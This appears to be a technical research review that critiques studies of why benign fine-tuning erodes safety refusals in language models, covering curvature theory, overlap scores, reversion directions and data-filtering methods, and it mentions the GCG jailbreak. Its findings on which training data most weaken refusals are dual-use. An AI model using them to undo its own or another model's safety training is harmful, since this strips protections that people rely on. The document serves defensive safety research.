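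Comparing the method with plain gradient ascent, which raises the loss on harmful content without using curvature, supports using H. With a similar limit on the size of the update, gradient ascent left Llama 3.1's rate of harmful answers at 24.5% and cut its score on a science test from 51.8 to 30.5. The curvature method brought the rate of harmful answers to 3.0%, with a science score of 53.3. But gradient ascent raised the loss on harmful content further, to 25.9 compared with 15.5 for the curvature method. A high loss on harmful content therefore doesn't produce refusals by itself, which makes it harder to explain why the repair works.

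The repair may work partly because the method also shrinks the LoRA weights at every step. When these weights are zero, the model is identical to the original, which already refused harmful requests. As the repair of Qwen progressed, the correlation between its losses on Dolly and those of the original model rose from 0.01 to 0.46, which suggests that it moved partly back towards the original. Shrinking the weights of a fully fine-tuned model wouldn't restore the original in the same way, which is consistent with the less complete repair after full fine-tuning. Bach and colleagues varied several other settings but didn't test the shrinking alone.

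## Can curvature explain and predict when harmless fine-tuning weakens safety?

Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples made safety-trained models comply with most harmful requests, even though the models' measured safety sharpness was low beforehand. Under the quadratic approximation, a random update of the same length would have done almost no damage. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer and colleagues, February 2026) proposes that harmless fine-tuning starts in a safe direction, but the curvature of the new task's loss then bends its path into the few directions where the safety loss is sharp.

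### The Alignment Instability Condition

The theory uses the curvature of two losses. F is the Fisher matrix on safety examples, and its top d eigenvectors are the sensitive directions. P is the projection that keeps only the part of a vector lying in those directions. The new task's loss has gradient g and Hessian H at the starting weights. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** Each of the top d eigenvalues of F is at least λ, and all the others add up to no more than a small number ε.
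- **Initial orthogonality.** The new task's gradient has almost no component in the sensitive directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
- **Curvature coupling.** The vector Hg, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move along it, does have a component there: ‖F^(1/2)PHg‖ ≥ γ.

The factor F^(1/2) weights each direction by the square root of its safety curvature, so γ measures both how strong the bend is and how much it damages safety.

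The proof follows gradient descent with very small steps. If t is the learning rate times the number of steps, the update is

Δ(t) ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg

The first term is the straight path and the second is the bend. One theorem gives the cost of entering the sensitive directions. The safety loss rises by at least ½‖F^(1/2)PΔ‖², minus an error that grows with the cube of the update's length. The other theorem gives the speed of entry:

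‖F^(1/2)PΔ(t)‖ ≥ ½γt² − εt − (terms of order t³)

If the last two terms are negligible, squaring ½γt² and halving it gives damage of at least γ²t⁴/8, so doubling the amount of training makes this minimum 16 times as large. Springer and colleagues state this fourth-power law with an extra factor of λ, which seems to be a mistake, because γ already includes the safety curvature and their proof ends with γ²t⁴.

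### A path that bends

A simple example is a model with two weights, x and y, which both start at zero. The new task's loss is −x + 0.5xy, and the safety loss is 50y². The safety loss depends only on y and has curvature 100 in that direction. The gradient of the new task's loss at the start is (−1, 0), so training initially moves along x, which doesn't change the safety loss.

As x grows, the term 0.5xy gives the new task's loss a slope along y, so training starts to push y down. To leading order, x ≈ t and y ≈ −0.25t², which makes the safety loss 3.125t⁴.

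| Training time t | x | y | Share of squared length along y | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.0025 | 0.06% | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.01 | 0.25% | 0.005 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.04 | 1% | 0.08 |

All the damage comes from the y part of the update. A defence that checked only the first gradient would find nothing to remove. Springer and colleagues use this argument against methods that project updates away from a fixed set of safety directions. Under their account, projection could still work if it continued throughout training and tracked how the sensitive directions change. In the two-weight example, even a fixed projection would work if it removed the y part of every gradient.

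They also present the fourth power as an explanation for the sudden safety failures that other researchers have seen. But for small t, a fourth power grows more slowly than a square. If the new task's gradient had a component of 0.1 along y from the start and the path didn't bend, the safety loss would be 0.5t². At t = 0.1 that is 0.005, about 16 times the loss from the bending path, and the two don't become equal until t = 0.4. Because loss under the fourth-power law grows slowly at first and steeply later, the law is a less natural explanation for refusals that weaken within five gradient steps, which the paper cites as part of the evidence it aims to explain.

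### Does the fourth power follow?

The proof has a gap where it combines the two theorems. The first theorem's error term is cubic in the length of the update. Along the path, that length is roughly proportional to t, so the error is of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t. If the error in the example were exactly t³, the lower bound on the damage would be 3.125t⁴ − t³. This is negative for t between 0 and 0.32, so it doesn't guarantee any damage in that range. Shrinking t usually fixes an argument of this kind, but here it makes the error larger relative to the t⁴ term.

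A fourth-power rate requires stronger conditions. One is that the safety curvature along the starting gradient must be exactly zero (gᵀFg = 0), whereas the theory requires only that the overlap be small. Any overlap makes the damage grow as t² at first. If the curvature is exactly zero, the t³ term also disappears, because the safety loss here is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, and a leading cubic term would make it negative on one side of the starting point.

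The second requirement is that the third and fourth derivatives of the safety loss, which also contribute to the t⁴ terms, don't cancel the effect of the bend. The three conditions don't rule out such cancellation. For example, if the new task stays the same but the safety loss becomes 50(y + 0.25x²)², the curvature at the starting weights is still 0 along x and 100 along y, γ is still 5, and the starting gradient still has no overlap with the sensitive direction. But the safety loss is now lowest along the curve y = −0.25x², which training follows almost exactly. The safety loss therefore grows as about 0.012t⁸. At t = 0.4 it is 0.000008, compared with 0.08 for the original safety loss.

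The example also satisfies the assumption of a perfect start, because a model whose log-odds of refusing depend only on y + 0.25x² would have this kind of safety loss for small moves. The law is therefore false as stated. In a real model, the path would match the valley this closely only by coincidence, and without that match the damage could still grow as t⁴. But the starting curvature and γ don't determine the size of the damage.

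The sensitive directions pose a similar difficulty because they rotate as the weights change. Springer and colleagues say this rotation changes only constant factors and lower-order corrections. But in their appendix, it subtracts a term ρt² from the bound, which has the same power of t as the term from the bend. The guarantee then holds only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation, and they don't estimate the size of either.

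### From a condition to "structurally inevitable"

The theorems assume a model that already gives the desired answers with exactly the desired probabilities. An appendix offers a weaker assumption, but this is the same quadratic lower bound on damage that the first theorem was supposed to prove, and it still excludes a model with room to improve on safety. If the safety loss in the example also had an upward slope of 0.1 along x, the slope would add 0.02 to the loss at t = 0.2, four times the 0.005 from the bend. A downward slope of the same size would make the model safer at first.

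Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable". They set out to prove that damage follows if the three conditions hold, so their argument applies to real models only if those models meet the conditions. They tested the first condition on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, and found that the eigenvalues of F fell off steeply in every module. However, they compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers and built each matrix from the gradients of 100 safe answers. Such a matrix has 4,096 eigenvalues, of which at most 100 can be nonzero, so at least 97% had to be zero.

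The argument depends on the third condition, but they didn't measure it, and they say the second-order calculation it requires would take too much computation. However, computing Hg takes a single Hessian-vector product, and because F is built from 100 gradients, weighting the result by safety curvature takes only 100 more inner products. The coupling could therefore be measured in a model of this size.

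They also didn't measure the fourth-power rate, which would have required tracking the damage during fine-tuning, because they scored each model only at the end. Some of their final scores count against the claim that the damage is inevitable. After LoRA fine-tuning on two of the harmless datasets, Llama's harmfulness score was 1.10 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.11 before.

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring the path that weights take during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from the Dolly instruction dataset and tracked how far the weights moved in "danger" directions, which they had found by fine-tuning the same model on harmful data. Early in training, movement in these directions rose from 0 to 6.0, while the safety score from a reward model fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. The movement then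 slowed, but the score dropped below 1.0.

The late collapse in safety resembles a fourth-power law, but Wang and colleagues observed that movement into dangerous directions was fast at first and slower later. If the path had started safe and then bent, the movement should have sped up. The effect on behaviour lagged behind this movement. A safety basin with a sharp edge would produce that delay, as would any score that changes only when answers flip. This evidence favours an overlap that exists from the start, though it is indirect because the dangerous directions aren't necessarily the ones where the safety loss curves most.

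### The overlap score

Springer and colleagues also tested whether curvature can identify risky fine-tuning data. Their overlap score for a weight matrix is

ΔᵀFΔ

where Δ is the matrix's update, compressed with the same random projection as the gradients in F. They then average the scores within each block of the network. Apart from the missing factor of ½, this is the quadratic formula for safety damage, computed separately for each matrix and with an empirical Fisher.

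They fine-tuned the two models on seven datasets, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
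| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples chosen for risk | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Explicitly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

In full fine-tuning, the two bad-advice datasets had overlap scores similar to those of the explicitly harmful data, while the three ordinary datasets scored much lower. The score didn't clearly separate the ordinary datasets from the risky Alpaca examples, which earlier researchers had picked because their gradients in Llama-2-7B-Chat resembled those of harmful data.

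That one failure is important because the chosen Alpaca examples are the only dataset here that looks harmless but was expected to be dangerous. Training Llama on them raised its harmfulness to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for random Alpaca examples. The bad financial and medical advice could hurt someone who followed it, which a reader could recognize without computing a Fisher matrix. The score also misses differences among the ordinary datasets. Qwen's harmfulness after training on GSM8K was 3.42, much closer to the 3.86 from bad medical advice than to the 2.15 from SamSum.

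Springer and colleagues did not correct the score for the size of the update, so a longer update in the same direction scores higher. That is reasonable for estimating total damage. But they interpret the score as a measure of how closely an update aligns with the sensitive directions, which would require dividing by ‖Δ‖² or comparing updates of equal length. Training on bad advice may have scored higher than training on ordinary answers only because it moved the weights further.

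The compression makes this problem worse. When a random projection reduces two vectors to 4,096 numbers each, the error in their inner product is typically 1/64 of the product of their lengths. If an update overlaps with the safety gradients by less than that, its score is mostly error. This error in the score averages the trace of F times ‖Δ‖², divided by 4,096. For a matrix with ten million weights, that is about 2,400 times the true score of an update in a random direction. A long update can therefore get a high score even if its direction is random. The paper mentions projection noise and the variety of the Alpaca data as possible reasons for the Alpaca failure.

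With LoRA, the score showed no clear relationship with harmfulness. One suggested reason is that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, which makes the original Fisher matrix a poorer guide. Another is that LoRA strengthens the curvature coupling, which the score leaves out. The second reason fails because Δ is the update that training produced, so it already includes any bend in the path. For the same reason, even a perfect overlap score would not test the theory that the path bends into the sensitive directions, since the score would be equally high for an update that pointed into them from the first step.

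Springer and colleagues suggest using the score to assess risk before deployment, and say that it needs only the fine-tuning data and a Fisher matrix computed in advance. But it also needs Δ, which is available only after fine-tuning, when a developer could test the model directly on harmful requests. The score could still be useful for behaviours that are hard to test, if someone showed that it ranks them correctly.

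### Curvature without conflicting gradients

Better evidence that curvature can undo earlier training comes from a much smaller model. The 2026 study *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* fine-tuned Pythia-70M on narrow data mixed with varying amounts of pretraining data, and calls the share of narrow data the "concentration". It then trained the model on pretraining data again, a phase it calls "reversion", and the model gradually lost what it had learned in fine-tuning.

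For each step of the reversion, the study split the change in the fine-tuning loss into a slope term and a curvature term. The curvature term mattered more as concentration increased. The fine-tuning loss was also sharper along the reversion update, and this sharpness rose steadily with concentration. Curvature can therefore erase fine-tuned behaviour even when the gradients of the two losses don't conflict.

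A loss of safety follows the same order of events, in which a model learns a behaviour late and from narrow data, then loses it during unrelated training. The study also measured curvature along the actual training steps, which the overlap score only approximates. But it measured loss rather than refusals, which may respond differently, and its model had about a hundredth of the weights of a seven-billion-weight chat model. Besides curvature, concentration also affects how well the model fits the narrow data and how far it has moved from its pretrained state.

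The split between slope and curvature terms depends on the size of the steps. Suppose an old loss has curvature 200 and no slope at the start, and the weights move 0.1 in a straight line. The loss rises by 1.0. If this happens in one step, the curvature term accounts for the whole rise. In ten equal steps, the curvature terms add up to only 0.1. The other 0.9 appears in the slope terms, even though curvature caused it, because the slope is no longer zero after the first step. A large curvature term within single steps, as in Pythia-70M, means that the steps were large relative to the curvature.

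The same arithmetic makes this account harder to separate from its best-known rival, gradient conflict, which holds that safety weakens when a training example's gradient points against the gradient of the safety loss, so that a step that lowers one loss raises the other. At a minimum of the safety loss, the safety gradient is zero, so there is nothing to conflict with. Once training has moved the weights to where the safety loss is higher, curvature has produced a safety gradient, and conflict becomes possible. Guo and colleagues found that even the examples with the least conflict broke refusals. This counts against the idea that conflict must be present at the start, but conflict may still have developed during training.

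### A pull back towards a more permissive state

Another explanation, which doesn't involve curvature, is that fine-tuning tends to return a model to an earlier state. Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Safety Reversion Under Fine-Tuning*, looked for this tendency in the model's activations, the internal values it computes while reading a prompt. The earlier state would be a chatbot that follows instructions but hasn't yet learned to refuse. Developers don't usually publish such a model, so Poppi and Lukas made substitutes by briefly training base models on helpful conversations. The reversion direction runs from the safety-trained model's average activation on 128 harmful prompts to the substitute's average activation on the same prompts.

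For Llama-3.1-8B, they built nine substitutes from three datasets, and their directions were similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.863. They fixed the direction and the test before running five new fine-tunings on instructions, mathematics or structured data. All five moved along the direction more than a matched random baseline. Movement along it made up 29.5% of the total path, compared with 6.8% at the 95th percentile of the baseline.

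In four runs, movement towards the permissive state and unsafe answers rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.958. That figure comes from three checkpoints in each run, and almost any two quantities that grow during training would correlate. Poppi and Lukas's interventions are more informative. During fine-tuning on Alpaca, they added either a penalty that blocked movement along the direction or a term that encouraged it. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers after 100 steps.

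| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Blocked | Encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.2 | 18.3 | 1.7 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.8 | 24.6 | 5.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.4 | 15.7 | 6.4 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.2 | 17.1 | 3.6 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.8 | 9.7 | 3.2 | 14.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.2 | 17.2 | 9.9 | 33.8 |

Blocking barely changed the loss on held-out Alpaca examples, so the models were still learning the task. The order is the same in all six models, and no curvature measure has been as consistent for safety.

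It is less clear that this particular direction is responsible. In a separate comparison, Poppi and Lukas blocked five random directions instead, and four of them also made the model safer. On average, the five random blocks lowered the rate of unsafe answers by 9.3 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for the reversion block run alongside them. However, Poppi and Lukas could identify the reversion direction and predict the sign of its effect in advance, which they could not do for the random directions.

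Another test weakens the link between movement along the reversion direction and harm. When the Llama model was also trained on its own safe responses to harmful requests, its unsafe answers fell from 20.7% to 0.4%, while this movement fell by only 31%. A model can evidently move far towards the permissive state and still refuse harmful requests if something else in its training maintains the refusals.

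The pull was present after a single step, when the change in activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.436 with the reversion direction. The similarity rose to 0.662 by step 100. As with the weight movements that Wang and colleagues tracked, there is little sign that the model first moves in a safe direction and only later turns toward an unsafe one. However, a direction that matters in activation space needn't correspond to a sharp direction in weight space. The two ideas can also be combined, with the pull explaining which way the model drifts and curvature explaining how much a given amount of drift weakens safety.

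### Sudden collapse in a first-order theory

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe the loss of safety in terms of the model's output probabilities. Their alignment score S is the probability that the model gives a safe response. To first order in the learning rate, they show that each step changes S by a sum of terms of the form

p(1 − p) × (rebound + drive)

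where p is the probability that a partly written response will end up safe. The driving force depends on whether the new training data resemble the model's safe or unsafe responses. The rebound force depends only on the model's current outputs and on how its training on one text affects its predictions on another.

In the simplest version, where texts don't affect each other, the rebound is

−p Σaᵢ² + (1 − p) Σbᵢ²

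Here aᵢ is the probability of token i among the model's safe responses, and bᵢ is its probability among the unsafe ones. Each sum is largest when the responses it covers are all alike. Suppose p is 0.9 and the unsafe responses start with any of ten equally likely tokens. If every safe response starts with the same token, the rebound is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If the safe responses also have ten equally likely first tokens, different from the unsafe ones, the rebound is −0.08, about eleven times weaker. Refusals learned from a single template should therefore be much easier to undo.

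The factor p(1 − p) could explain why safety sometimes seems to collapse suddenly. It is 0.0099 when the model is 99% likely to be safe, 0.09 at 90% and 0.25 at 50%. With constant forces, safety would therefore decline slowly at first, and about 25 times faster by the time it reached 50%. So a delayed collapse doesn't require a bent path or a fourth-power law. The factor is also related to curvature, since it is the Fisher matrix in the earlier model whose only weight is its log-odds of refusing.

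Huang and colleagues tested the prediction about narrow data with Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They taught the base models basic instruction-following, then used one of four datasets to train each for safety. The datasets ranged from a single fixed refusal template to refusals in many styles. Afterwards they trained each model on either unsafe answers or the harmless Alpaca dataset. Among models at the same level of safety, those trained on narrower refusals lost their safety faster, even when the later data were harmless.

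The experiment didn't measure the two forces, which involve quantities too large to compute for a language model, so it supports the prediction without confirming the mechanism. It also agrees with the results from Pythia-70M, where narrower data led to sharper curvature along the reversion path. The same fragility could be described as low diversity in the outputs or as high curvature in the weights. Under either description, the effects of safety training should last longer if the refusals are more varied, and a developer can vary them without measuring curvature.

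The theory assumes that the influence of one text on another stays roughly stable during training. Other researchers have checked this assumption only for short fine-tuning runs on limited data. The theory would not cover training long enough to change the model more deeply.

### Scoring the data before fine-tuning

Methods that warn of a loss of safety before fine-tuning mostly use the slope of the loss. Wang and colleagues score each training example by the single training step it would cause. They measure how far that step points in a danger direction, subtract how far it points in a safety direction, and add up the results over the network. Finding the two directions requires some fine-tuning on safety data and on harmful data, but none on the data being scored. The scores tracked risk in three models and two datasets, and carried over from LoRA to full fine-tuning.

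They first divide each step by its length because, without this correction, examples with short answers got higher scores even though they didn't always do more damage. The same problem could affect the overlap score. It applies to whole runs instead of single examples, but it has no such correction, and the datasets it compares have very different kinds of answers.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) tested a slope-based score by using it to filter Tulu 3, a large public instruction dataset, removing the 20% of examples whose gradients were most aligned with those of unsafe responses. Qwen, Llama and Olmo models trained on the rest were more resistant to GCG, an attack that adds an automatically optimised string of text to a harmful request. The attack's success rate fell by up to 22%, more than when a language model chose which examples to remove, and the models largely kept their abilities.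 In another test, gradients linked insecure code in the training data to the broadly harmful behaviour it caused, with an AUC of up to 0.865, where guessing gives 0.5. The best result used gradients from models that already showed this behaviour, which a developer would not have in advance.

The size of an example's gradient can also help predict whether fine-tuning on it will weaken safety. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 Dolly examples, chosen by the size of the gradient each one produced in the original model.

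| Examples used | Qwen2.5-7B, attack success (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, VISAGE | Llama-3.1-8B, attack success (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, VISAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.1 | 78.5 | 3.2 | 67.7 |
| Largest gradients | 18.4 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 48.9 |
| Random | 12.7 | 57.0 | 9.8 | 52.8 |
| Closest to the median gradient | 5.8 | 65.5 | 4.9 | 59.3 |

The examples with the largest gradients were mostly questions with very short answers, unlike the long answers a chat model would normally give. Training on them left the models' outputs closer to those of the pretrained versions, which fits the idea of a pull back towards the pretrained model. There was much weaker evidence that larger gradients point more towards the pretrained weights. The correlation was only 0.18 to 0.41 in parts of the last layer, and there was no relationship in the middle layers.

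The simplest explanation is that examples with large gradients change a model more. Llama's outputs after training on them had a KL divergence of 0.14 from the original model's, compared with 0.06 for the middling examples. Bach and colleagues argue that gradient size isn't the whole explanation, because clipping large gradients during training didn't solve the problem. But clipping does little under AdamW, the optimizer they used. Their method needs only one gradient per example, so a curvature score for harmless data would have to outperform it to justify the extra computation. The overlap score failed on the only dataset it has been tested on so far.
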